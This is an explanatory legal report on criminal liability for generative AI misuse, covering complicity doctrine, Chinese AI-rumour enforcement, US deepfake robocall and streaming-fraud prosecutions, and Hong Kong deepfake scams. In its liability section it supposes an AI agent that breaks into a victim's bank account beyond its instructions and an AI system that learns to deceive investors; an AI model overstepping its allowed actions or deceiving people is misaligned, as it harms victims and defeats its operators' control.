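# Early criminal prosecutions involving generative AI and who is held liable

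## Who can be criminally liable for what a generative model produces?

Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned from large collections of existing material. Since 2023, people have used it to fabricate news, imitate voices in fraud schemes, and make sexual images of real people and of children. Prosecutors in China, the United States, Europe and elsewhere have brought criminal charges in response. Several people and companies usually have a part in the harm a model's output does, and the main question in these cases is which of them committed a crime.

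The model itself cannot be the defendant. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains that an AI system has no legal personality. It holds no rights or duties, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) traces the German rule to the idea that a crime is a conscious decision to break the law, which only a human being can make. American and Chinese prosecutors likewise charge people or companies. The Law Commission raises the possibility of giving some future systems legal personality, which companies and a river in New Zealand already have. That could fill gaps in which nobody is liable, but it could also protect developers from liability, and courts would need a way to punish an offender that has no body and perhaps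 no money.

### From the developer to the platform

A hypothetical case illustrates who might be criminally liable. A man pays a website to generate a video in which a restaurant owner appears to bribe a health inspector. He sends it to her with a demand for $20,000 and posts it online when she refuses.

The developer, the first party involved in that video, trained a general-purpose video model that advertisers and film studios use every day. A tool maker trained a copy of the model further on faces, so that a few photographs are enough to put a real person into a scene, and sold the result on a forum as a way to get "leverage" over people. An operator bought the tool, put it behind a website with a payment page, and wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any customer input. The user, here the blackmailer, is the person who prompts the model and obtains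 or spreads the output. The platform is here a social network where thousands of people watched the clip.

In practice, the chain is often shorter or more complicated. A company that trains a model and offers it to the public as a chatbot is both developer and operator. When someone downloads a model and runs it at home, there is no operator. The Law Commission lists seven stages, from collecting training data to monitoring the finished system, and a different entity in a different country may carry out each one.

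### What a prosecutor has to prove

A conviction normally requires a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. That state of mind (intent in the broad sense) may be purpose, knowledge or, for some offences, recklessness, which means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. Some offences also require that the defendant caused a particular result. The Law Commission explains that, in English law, the result must be one that would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct and was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of it. An unconnected event between the conduct and the result can break the chain of causation. Blackmail in English law requires no such result because the crime lies in the demand, whether or not the restaurant owner pays.

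All this is easy to prove against the blackmailer. He made the demand, and his prompt describing the bribe and his message naming the sum are evidence of his state of mind. *Artificial Guilt?*, a 2026 guide to US law published in Just Security by WilmerHale lawyers Josh Geltzer and Jeff Habenicht, concludes that AI assistance leaves the analysis of a user's liability essentially unchanged, just as help from a human accomplice would.

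*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) also treats the ordinary user as a straightforward case, but identifies a possible gap with AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little supervision. Suppose the blackmailer tells an agent to frighten the owner into paying, and the agent then breaks into her bank account. According to the paper, he is liable for a larger crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as possible, but not for an unrelated crime that he neither intended nor foresaw. Prosecutors in England have had more to prove since 2016, when the UK Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* that foresight is only evidence of intent. These rules concern human accomplices, and how far courts would extend them to software is an open question.

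The developer trained a model, the tool maker sold software, the operator ran a website and the platform hosted a clip, all of which are ordinary acts on their face. The developer can argue that the harm came from the blackmailer's own free decision. Where nobody expected the output, the defence can also argue that often nobody can explain why a model produced what it did. The Law Commission regards this opacity as a real obstacle because it makes it hard to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct.

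### Helping someone else's crime

To hold someone other than the user liable, a prosecutor will often need to prove complicity, which is liability for knowingly helping or encouraging another person's crime. The dispute is then about intent, and countries require different levels of it.

In the United States, the bar for liability as an accomplice or conspirator is high. A person aids and abets a crime by taking a deliberate step to further it, with the purpose of seeing it succeed. Conspiracy requires an agreement with the same aim. Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill* takes its reasoning from a 1967 California decision, *People v. Lauria*. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and admitted knowing that some of his customers were prostitutes who took clients' calls through it. He gave them no special advantages and tolerated them as long as they paid their bills. The court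 held that knowing about the crime was not enough without intending to further it.

Geltzer and Habenicht compare two later federal prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising website, edited advertisements for prostitution to disguise what they offered and coached advertisers in evading the site's moderation. Two executives pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx was indicted in 2014 for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated warnings from federal agencies. It had given those pharmacies the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. The two lawyers infer from the contrast that courts will consider how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the defendant shaped the business around them. This inference is plausible but not settled, because prosecutors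 never explained why they dropped the FedEx case.

On that reasoning, the hypothetical tool maker is at risk of liability because he advertised leverage over real people. The operator's liability depends on what investigators find. A system prompt telling the model to make compromising scenes look authentic would weigh heavily against him. HaystackID's *When AI Becomes Accomplice* reports that explicit instructions did so at first instance against the people behind the Chinese chatbot AlienChat.

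German law appears to set a lower bar. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues examined how it applies to one offence, generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed hypothetical scenarios separately, then resolved their differences together. They concluded that the user is the perpetrator and that the person responsible for the model may be an aider. Consciously accepting the risk can be enough intent for aiding, and German lawyers call this conditional intent.

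The prosecutors argue that state-of-the-art filters make a charge against a provider unlikely, while missing or outdated ones may show that the provider accepted the risk. Terms of use that forbid CSAM don't protect the provider, and prosecutors can use them as evidence that it saw the danger. Technical expertise may count against a defendant for the same reason. Safeguards for a downloadable model must be up to date when the user downloads it, and those for an online service must be up to date at every request. This is a careful interpretation of the statute, but a conviction would still require judges to agree with it.

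The developer is the hardest to hold liable under either approach. Most people use a general-purpose model lawfully, and its maker typically offers criminals only what it offers everyone else, which makes its position similar to FedEx's. Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, said in August 2025 that developers of neutral tools who lack criminal intent should generally not be held liable for other people's misuse. He was speaking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, but added that the law is technology-neutral. In Germany, the developer's distance from the crime protects it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues find that when a third party has modified a model, liability for aiding shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, which in the invented case is the tool maker.

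A prosecutor could instead charge a developer on the theory that releasing the model was itself reckless. Cases involving older technologies suggest such a charge would be hard to bring or win. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show and later pleaded guilty. Geltzer and Habenicht think that for such a charge to succeed, a developer would probably have to ignore warnings as specific as those in *People v. Knoller*, a California homicide case in which a woman kept walking two aggressive dogs unmuzzled after about thirty earlier incidents. Investigators are nonetheless pursuing the question in Florida, where the attorney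 general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI according to Jones Walker's *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability For Developers* (2026), and in Paris, over the chatbot Grok.

A platform's liability depends mainly on what it knows. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material that users store on its servers if it does not know about the material and acts without delay once it does. The social network is therefore exempt until the restaurant owner reports the clip. If it then does nothing, it loses the exemption, although a prosecutor would still have to prove an offence. People who run sites for a criminal purpose are in a different position. The British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a new offence, aimed at moderators and administrators, of carrying out certain internet activity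 with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse.

### How a company commits a crime

Everyone in the hypothetical chain except the blackmailer may well be a company, and a company has no mind that could form intent. Legal systems handle this differently. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *New York Central* (1909) that a corporation is liable for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit. In Germany, only a human being can commit a crime, so according to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, the person legally responsible for the company would be liable, not the engineers under them.

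The United Kingdom has moved towards the American position. Since 29 June 2026, under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, an organisation commits any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. The rule covers companies of every size, and a good compliance programme is no defence (Osborne Clarke, *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability*, 2026).

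Section 250 still requires a person to have committed an offence. The Law Commission gives the example of a firm whose AI system writes to investors unsupervised and learns that false statements sell better. Knowingly or recklessly making such statements is a crime, but no employee read the messages or knew of any particular lie, and recklessness would require proof that someone saw the risk and unreasonably took it. If nobody did, there may be no offence to attribute to the company.

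### Criminal cases and other proceedings

Many famous AI disputes are not criminal. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong, after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The restaurant owner could also bring a civil suit, over the video or the platform's failure to remove it. In an English court she would have to prove her case on the balance of probabilities, whereas a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Carelessness can be enough for civil liability, but not for an offence that requires intent.

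Regulators and police can also impose penalties without a criminal prosecution. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the British minister Sarah Jones tells MPs that general-purpose chatbots such as Grok would have to remove illegal intimate images proactively or face enforcement by Ofcom, the communications regulator. A fine from Ofcom is a regulatory penalty and leaves no one with a criminal record. In China, the police can impose administrative penalties, including fines and short periods of detention, without a criminal trial, so a news report that police "detained" someone over an AI-generated rumour may not describe a prosecution.

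### Three legal routes to a conviction

Most prosecutors can start with technology-neutral offences, such as fraud and extortion, which apply whatever tool the defendant used. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and Criminal Law*, distinguishes using AI to produce content that is itself unlawful from using it to help commit some other crime. The bribery video is an example of the second, because the crime is extortion and the statute doesn't need to mention AI. These offences cover the user well, but they cover the tool maker only through complicity, which raises difficulties over intent.

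AI-specific offences, which name generated content or AI tools, can remove that trouble. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing, including a program or a service, for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. The maximum sentence is five years. Prosecutors need not show that any customer used the tool. Someone accused of possessing or supplying one has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. Company officers who consent to the offence or connive at it are also guilty. Internet providers are exempt if they merely transmit the material, or if they host it unknowingly and remove it promptly on finding out. The section had not come into force by July 2026. It would not cover the invented blackmail tool, because it applies only to tools for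 creating child sexual abuse images.

The remaining route is to place duties on providers. A legislature requires companies to filter, report or remove certain material and punishes breaches with a regulatory fine or a criminal penalty. British politicians disagreed over which to use in 2026. In March, the House of Lords voted to make it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that produces certain illegal content. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). MPs rejected the chatbot offence on 14 April. In the same debate, they backed criminal liability for senior technology executives whose companies fail to take down non-consensual intimate images, according to Figueiredo's *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (2026). The Act that Parliament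 then passed gives ministers the power to put AI services under the Online Safety Act's duties and Ofcom's fines.

Such duties can also matter in a prosecution for something else. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that whether a developer complies may bear on intent. If a developer's own risk assessment listed fake videos for extortion as a risk and the developer did nothing about it, the assessment would be part of the prosecution's evidence.

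## What happened to people who used AI to fabricate news and voices?

In late April 2023, an article on a Chinese publishing platform falsely claimed that a train had killed nine construction workers in the north-western province of Gansu. On 5 May, police from the Gansu city of Pingliang detained a man surnamed Hong, who had produced the story with ChatGPT. It was the first detention over the use of ChatGPT that Chinese police had made public.

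Cyber police traced the article to a media company registered in Shenzhen. Hong was the company's legal representative, according to *Police in Gansu hold man they say spread fake news* (Zhang, 2023). About ten days after the story appeared, officers searched his home and computer. Hong confessed to feeding details of old trending stories into ChatGPT to get several versions of one article, the South China Morning Post reported in *ChatGPT: China detains man for allegedly generating fake train crash news*. The versions differed enough to pass the platform's check for duplicates, and he posted them from accounts he had acquired. Police said he wanted to make money from high traffic. The story drew about 15,000 views.

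Police suspected Hong of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a public-order offence that carries up to five years in prison, or ten in especially severe cases, according to Madhyamam's *ChatGPT used to generate fake news of train crash*. The authorities extended the offence to online rumours in 2013. Neither the police nor a court appears to have published what happened after Hong's detention.

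Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video, had taken effect that January. Article 6 of the *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* forbids providers and users from making or spreading fake news with such services. Fortune (2023) described Hong's detention as one of the first enforcement actions under these rules. But government departments issued the rules, and in China only a statute can create a crime, so police accused Hong under the Criminal Law of an offence that doesn't mention AI.

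### Administrative penalties and criminal charges

Chinese police use the Public Security Administration Punishments Law to punish fabricated stories without a trial. A revised version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *China Monitor #2* from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China. Anyone who disturbs public order by deliberately spreading rumours, or by falsely reporting a danger, epidemic, disaster or police emergency, faces five to ten days' detention and a possible fine of up to 1,000 yuan (about $150). In minor cases the penalty is up to five days' detention or a fine. The maximum fine used to be 500 yuan, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site.

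China's Criminal Law has a separate offence of fabricating and deliberately spreading false information, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison, or seven where the consequences are serious. It covers only invented dangers, epidemics, disasters and police emergencies, and only where the story seriously disrupts social order. "Picking quarrels" carries a higher maximum sentence and is not limited to those subjects, so police can use it against almost any false story they think caused disorder. The Pingliang police chose it for Hong even though a story about a fatal train crash would arguably fit the narrower offence.

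### Fake news as a business

A court did apply the narrower offence in November 2023, when judges in Shangyu, a district of Shaoxing in eastern China, convicted two company owners, Zhang and Chen, over a fake video of a fire at an industrial park. According to *Two men sentenced for spreading AI-generated fake videos* (Quan, 2023), their firm began by editing anime, then turned to AI software that combined trending material into new clips. It illegally bought more than 2,900 accounts and published more than 10,000 unverified videos. Only twenty of these dealt with accidents, disasters or emergencies, but those twenty drew more than 1.6 million views. The offence covers only those subjects, so the other videos, even if misleading, probably had little effect on the case.

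Both men pleaded guilty, and the court sentenced each to thirteen months in prison. Quan also reports six months' probation, while Sixth Tone reports only the prison term, so it is unclear how much of the sentence the men served. Tang, who had edited the fire video at the owners' request, faced separate proceedings.

In 2024, police arrested twelve people linked to a technology company over invented stories about a missing four-year-old girl in Shanghai. The group had spread the stories through more than 100 accounts, according to *AI-Generated Fake News on Missing Child Incident Leads to Arrests* (2024), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The entry gives no verdicts.

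False stories about companies are harder to fit into the rumour offence because they rarely involve a disaster or an epidemic. Two people in Shanghai used AI to produce false articles and images about car makers including Xiaomi, NIO and Volvo, and published 700,000 posts through thousands of accounts. The authorities charged them with illegal business operations, which means trading in breach of state regulations, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Chinese Car Companies, Leading to Arrests* (2026). Because the charge concerns the trade in posts, prosecutors need not show that any single article caused panic.

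Smaller offenders usually get an administrative penalty. In August 2026, China's Ministry of Public Security published fourteen cases of rumours about businesses. One man used AI to fake a video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Another faked a crash involving a particular brand, along with a video of a company's head. Most of the people received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026).

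In June 2026, police in the south-western Chinese province of Sichuan found a made-up post by a woman surnamed Dong about a supermarket worker who had disarmed a drunk man with a knife. The post was written by Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. Dong had joined online groups that shared tips on earning money from AI-written posts. Jiang (2026), in *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content*, reports that she had earned 15 yuan (about $2) from nearly a year of such posts.

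Police also released Dong's prompts, in which she had asked for a recent news story that was "true and based on verifiable evidence", with a sensational headline. They accepted that she believed the chatbot's output, but considered her reckless and imposed an administrative penalty. A criminal court would have had a harder decision, because the Criminal Law offence requires that the defendant either fabricated the story or knew it was false, and here the model had invented it against her instructions.

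ByteDance owns both Doubao and Toutiao, the platform where Dong posted. Regulations from 2023 require both providers and users to avoid generating false and harmful information, but Jiang mentions no action against ByteDance. Although a Chinese court has convicted the people behind a chatbot over its obscene output, the police announcements about rumours deal almost entirely with users.

### Invented disasters

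Fake floods and accidents are clearly covered by the rumour offence, but most of the people who made them in 2026 received administrative penalties. During that summer's floods, the authorities detained four people and penalised 23 others over AI-made videos and images, according to the OECD's *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation* (2026).

On 10 August, the ministry published fifteen more flood and typhoon cases, several of them involving AI. A 37-year-old man in Shenzhen altered official typhoon notices, and a man in Qingyuan forged announcements that schools and businesses were closing. Two others made up a story about a food courier clinging to a utility pole in the storm because the delivery company still expected ten deliveries. All fifteen cases ended in administrative penalties, according to Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties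 for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China's cybersecurity authority reveals* (2026).

Police took a harder line with three of the people on a list of ten AI cases from 24 November, which the state news agency Xinhua reprinted as *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (2026). Police had taken "criminal compulsory measures" against them, meaning steps such as detention or bail before any trial. A user surnamed Ma had faked the collapse of the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon, with people running for their lives. Another, surnamed Wu, had faked a flood at a Guangzhou night market, with water almost as high as the power lines. The third, surnamed Han, had posted pictures of himself in police uniform in front of police vehicles. None of the three had been tried when the list was announced.

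The other seven cases ended in administrative penalties. They included a false norovirus outbreak across four provinces, a fake production line for poisoned rice and a claim that someone had swapped a student's university entrance papers. It's hard to find a rule that separates the two groups. The Criminal Law offence explicitly covers invented epidemics, yet the norovirus story brought only an administrative penalty, while a man who posed in a police uniform and reported no emergency became a criminal suspect. The ministry did not say which offence it suspected in each case. How far a story spreads and how much alarm it causes presumably matter, but the police make the initial decision and don't publish their reasons.

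### Campaign figures and labels

Official totals are large, but they mostly count rumours of every kind, not just those made with AI. Chinese police arrested more than 1,500 suspects and punished more than 10,700 people between December 2023 and April 2024, according to Xinhua's *China arrests over 1,500 for illegal acts related to cyberspace rumors* (2024). In 2024 as a whole, they apprehended more than 47,000 people for online rumours and hype, according to Jiang's *Ministry cracks down on online rumormongers* (2025). They had handled more than 11,000 rumour cases in 2026 by mid-September, according to ministry figures in Zhang's *公安机关依法打击网络谣言、电话短信“轰炸”等问题* (2026).

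AI accounts for a small part of the online rumour cases Chinese police handle. *China Investigates Over 170 Cases of AI-Generated Rumors*, from the news aggregator 0dev, gives a ministry figure of just over 170 cases and 190 people punished in the first half of 2026. Police handled more than 8,000 rumour cases of all kinds in roughly the same period, according to *今年以来全国公安机关共查处网络谣言案8000余起* (Li, 2026). If both counts use the same definitions, about one case in fifty involved AI. The published totals don't separate convictions from administrative penalties, and they measure police activity rather than the amount of fake news.

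Since 1 September 2025, the Chinese government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) have also imposed labelling duties on AI services, platforms and users. An AI service must add a hidden label to each file's metadata, recording that AI made it and which provider produced it. If the content might mislead the public, the service must also add a visible or audible label. Platforms must check uploads for these labels and warn viewers when they find them or detect other signs of AI. Users must declare AI-made content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

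A service can supply a file without the visible label if the user asks, but it must first explain the user's responsibilities and then keep the logs for at least six months. Those logs could help police trace the author of a fake.

The measures contain no penalties of their own and leave enforcement to existing laws. So far the regulator has mostly acted against accounts. In February 2026, it announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items (TechNode, 2026). Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called this the first major labelling enforcement that Beijing had disclosed. In April the regulator punished three platforms for breaking the labelling rules, with measures that included warnings and orders to fix the problem, and penalised the individuals responsible (China Daily, 2026). These are regulatory penalties, and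 a missing label is not in itself a crime.

### Do the rumour offences punish speech?

The main objection to this system is that the police decide what is a rumour, and sometimes they are wrong. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for making false statements after he warned colleagues about the illness later named COVID-19. No AI was involved, but generative AI gives officials another reason to dismiss an inconvenient report. As soon as Hong's detention became public, Gizmodo's *Police in China Arrest Man for Allegedly Lying About a Train Crash* suggested that a state could discredit real news by attributing it to a chatbot. There is no evidence that this happened in Hong's case.

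The authorities' wider control of online speech makes the objection stronger. In the same week as the February 2026 labelling penalties, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which enforces the labelling rules, began a month-long campaign against posts that promote opposition to marriage and having children. Chinascope's *Beijing Launches Campaign to Boost Birth Rates by Censoring Anti-Marriage Content Online* describes the campaign as part of the effort to raise the birth rate. The targeted posts are opinions, which can't be false in the way a fake flood report is. In May the regulator penalised more than 98,000 independent accounts (Li, 2026, *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing*) for failings such as publishing news about public policy without naming a source, though such news may well be true.

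Officials defend the rules by citing harm. Shanxi province's internet regulator argues that AI fakes are realistic, spread quickly and easily cause panic. Police say the altered typhoon notices interfered with disaster relief, and that false crash videos damage companies and worry their customers. The Ministry of Public Security describes its campaigns as governing the internet according to law.

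The ministry's published AI cases support much of this defence. The stories were invented, most of the authors wanted traffic or money, and a fake flood warning can do real damage during a flood. But the police choose which cases to publish, so the lists can't show how often they punish someone for a true or merely unwelcome statement. Most of these cases reach a judge only if the person punished challenges the penalty. Even on the published lists, some of the disorder looks slight. One person on the November list was penalised for faking a celebrity's complaint about a cancelled show.

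### Two fake voices in the United States

American prosecutors have no comparable offence. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Under the lead opinion, a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. To prosecute someone over a faked recording, prosecutors must therefore use a statute that protects something specific, such as voting or the running of a school.

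Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary on 23 January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and told people to "save" their vote for the general election in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted he was behind it. The state charged him with voter suppression, which carries three and a half to seven years in prison, and with impersonating a candidate, which carries up to a year in jail (Fortune, 2024). On 13 June 2025, a jury acquitted him of every charge (Associated Press, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025).

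Kramer admitted arranging the call, so the trial was about the other elements of the offences. Voter suppression in New Hampshire means knowingly trying to deter someone from voting by deceptive or misleading means. The defence argued that the primary was meaningless because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, according to WMUR's *Man found not guilty on all charges at trial over AI robocalls* (2025). On that view, there was no real election to deter anyone from voting in. On the question of intent, Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI and had not been trying to influence a vote he didn't consider real.

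On the impersonation charge, the defence argued that Biden had not put his name on the ballot, although he won as a write-in, and that the message never named him. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so it is impossible to know which of these points persuaded them. Kramer had also said publicly that Biden's wide margin showed the call had not reduced turnout, but that was a weaker argument because the statute covers attempts. None of the defence's arguments depended on the voice being synthetic rather than a human impressionist's.

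The acquittal didn't affect the civil consequences. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, had fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, and officials said after the verdict that the penalty still stood. Voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, also sued him and three companies that helped distribute the call, which had displayed a false caller ID. All three companies settled, and two acknowledged in a consent judgment, announced by the League, that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters". A court order against Kramer then ended the suit.

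The second case began in 2024 with a recording in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks, including some about Black students' test results. Police concluded that Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, had made it with AI software. They believed he was retaliating because Eiswert had been looking into his handling of school money. Prosecutors charged Darien with theft, stalking, retaliating against a witness and disrupting the school.

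In April 2025, Darien took a deal and entered an Alford plea to a single misdemeanour of disturbing school operations, according to Newsday. This plea let him accept the strength of the evidence without admitting guilt, but it counts as a conviction. Prosecutors dropped the other charges and asked for six months in jail. The judge imposed four months, citing Darien's apology, the television station KVIA reported. Eiswert told the court that he was slowly rebuilding his career but that the experience would never leave him.

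The offence in the plea deal protects the school's routine and required no finding about what the recording had done to Eiswert, its target. Because the other charges never went to trial, the case also leaves open whether faking a recording of a colleague can amount to stalking or to retaliation against a witness.

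## How are fraud and malware cases that involve generative AI charged?

A fake is much easier to prosecute when someone uses it to get money, because fraud is a crime whatever technology is used. In the United States, federal wire fraud covers any scheme to obtain money or property through false statements that matter to the victim, if the scheme uses interstate communications such as the internet. Prosecutors in New York used this law against Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, in what the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) calls the department's first criminal case over AI-assisted music streaming fraud.

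### Generated songs and automated listeners

Streaming services such as Spotify share revenue with the owners of the songs people play. From 2017 to 2024, Smith collected royalties on songs played almost entirely by bots, software-controlled accounts that streamed his tracks continuously. According to his 2024 indictment, he worked out early on that 1,040 such accounts could each play about 636 songs a day. At about half a cent each, those 661,440 daily plays would earn roughly $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Smith later ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time, according to Compton's *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (2026). In one month of 2023 they generated 80.9 million streams, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026).

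Smith needed a vast number of songs so that each would get only a few plays, because millions of plays of a single unknown song would have looked suspicious. He could not write that many, so he got hundreds of thousands of generated tracks from an AI music company.

Smith's central deception was passing off automated plays as real listening, which is what the platforms pay for. Uploading generated songs was not itself the fraud. A distributor flagged his streams as abuse in March 2018 and warned that October that it would pull his releases, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). Smith lied in response, calling the warning "absolutely wrong and crazy". Such denials help prosecutors because they make it hard for a defendant to claim he didn't know the plays broke the rules.

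The victims were the platforms and the musicians on them. The services divide up a share of their revenue, so the $8,091,843.64 that Smith took over seven years left less for everyone else, even if the loss to any one musician was tiny. Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had no real effect on artists or songwriters.

The indictment charged Smith with wire fraud, wire fraud conspiracy and money laundering conspiracy, each with a maximum sentence of twenty years. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud conspiracy, which carried a maximum of five years, and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. Prosecutors sought a sentence of nearly four years. On 6 October Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to eighteen months.

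Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that the judge called the fraud "extremely serious" and emphasized how long it had lasted. The US Attorney, Jamie McDonald, focused more on the technology, saying that Smith had "exploited super intelligence technology to generate a fraud". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The charge would have been the same if Smith had paid people to write the songs. Danish authorities had secured a conviction for streaming fraud before the American case began.

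Prosecutors charged only Smith in the indictment, although they described the unnamed head of an AI music company as one of his co-conspirators. To convict a supplier like that, they would have to prove that he agreed to the fraud, not just that he sold songs in bulk.

### Posing as executives and lawyers

In November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, alleging that they used AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and took about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026) describes them as foreign nationals, and *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the scheme used both voice and video.

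Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, describes a scheme that combined two impersonations. A supposed managing director would tell an employee about a confidential deal and say that the firm's solicitors would be in touch. A supposed solicitor then called with the bank details, and the first call made the second believable. Reported losses include about $11.5 million from a British technology company and nearly $5 million from a Missouri hospital system.

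The charges include wire fraud, money laundering and aggravated identity theft, none of which is specific to AI. Aggravated identity theft can raise the sentence for a deepfake of a real person, because it adds a mandatory two years in prison when someone knowingly uses another person's identity to commit certain felonies, including wire fraud. Using the person's name can be enough, and the statutory definition also includes voice prints. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court limited the offence to cases where the misuse of identity is at the heart of the crime. Impersonating a company's chief executive to obtain a payment seems to meet that test, but using an invented identity would not.

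All three men have been charged, but none has been convicted. Police arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in the UK, and the United States is seeking their extradition. Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges.

### Hong Kong's deepfake fraud cases

Hong Kong prosecutors usually charge organised fraud as conspiracy to defraud, which carries up to fourteen years in prison. The offence is an agreement to cheat someone by dishonest means, so prosecutors need not prove which member of a group operated the software in a particular call. Police arrested nine people for this offence in August 2023, in the city's first detected case involving AI face-swapping. The Hong Kong government told legislators that the suspects had allegedly used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000 (about US$26,000).

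In October 2024, Hong Kong police announced 27 arrests over a romance scam that had allegedly taken HK$360 million (US$46 million). Lo's *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* reports that members used deepfake technology in video calls to replace their faces with those of attractive women. The victims included men in Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan, India and Singapore. Police said the group had operated for more than a year and wanted victims to invest in cryptocurrency, according to RTHK's *Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance* (2024). CTV News' *Deepfake romance scam raked in US$46 million from men across Asia* reports that police held the 21 men and six women on suspicion of offences including conspiracy to defraud. No court outcome in the case appears to have been published.

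A separate case with a similar method has progressed further, with police charging nine more people. The Standard's *Police charge nine more in 34m deepfake crypto scam* describes two scam centres in Kowloon Bay where male and female recruits learned to pose as wealthy women on dating platforms. They used AI-generated pictures and, in some cases, deepfake video calls, then steered victims to fake investment sites. The alleged losses exceed HK$34 million. Overseas groups controlled the sites, and the Hong Kong members reportedly kept 40 to 50 per cent of the takings.

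Police arrested 31 people. By February 2026 they had charged 14, including the alleged mastermind, with conspiracy to defraud. Four of the 14 also face charges of dealing with the proceeds of crime. According to The Witness, a magistrate released eleven defendants on bail on 11 February, kept three in custody, and adjourned the case to 29 April so that prosecutors could prepare to move it to the District Court. The District Court can impose at most seven years in prison, half the maximum for conspiracy to defraud. None of the 14 had been convicted as of the February hearing.

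Sentences for technology frauds that did not involve AI give some idea of the likely sentences in cases that do. The Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Prosecutions Hong Kong 2025* describes a delivery van fitted with a fake mobile phone mast, which sent messages that seemed to come from a payment service. Its operator received fifteen months for conspiracy to defraud and a radio offence. Three young men who sent phishing texts in a courier company's name admitted conspiracy to defraud, and the one with the most serious role received two years and four months.

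### The Arup theft

The best-known deepfake fraud has produced no reported conviction. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$26 million) after a video conference with people who appeared to be senior colleagues. Police learned of it on 29 January, after the money was gone, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). Arup later confirmed that it was the victim and that the criminals had used fake voices and images, MyJoyOnline reports.

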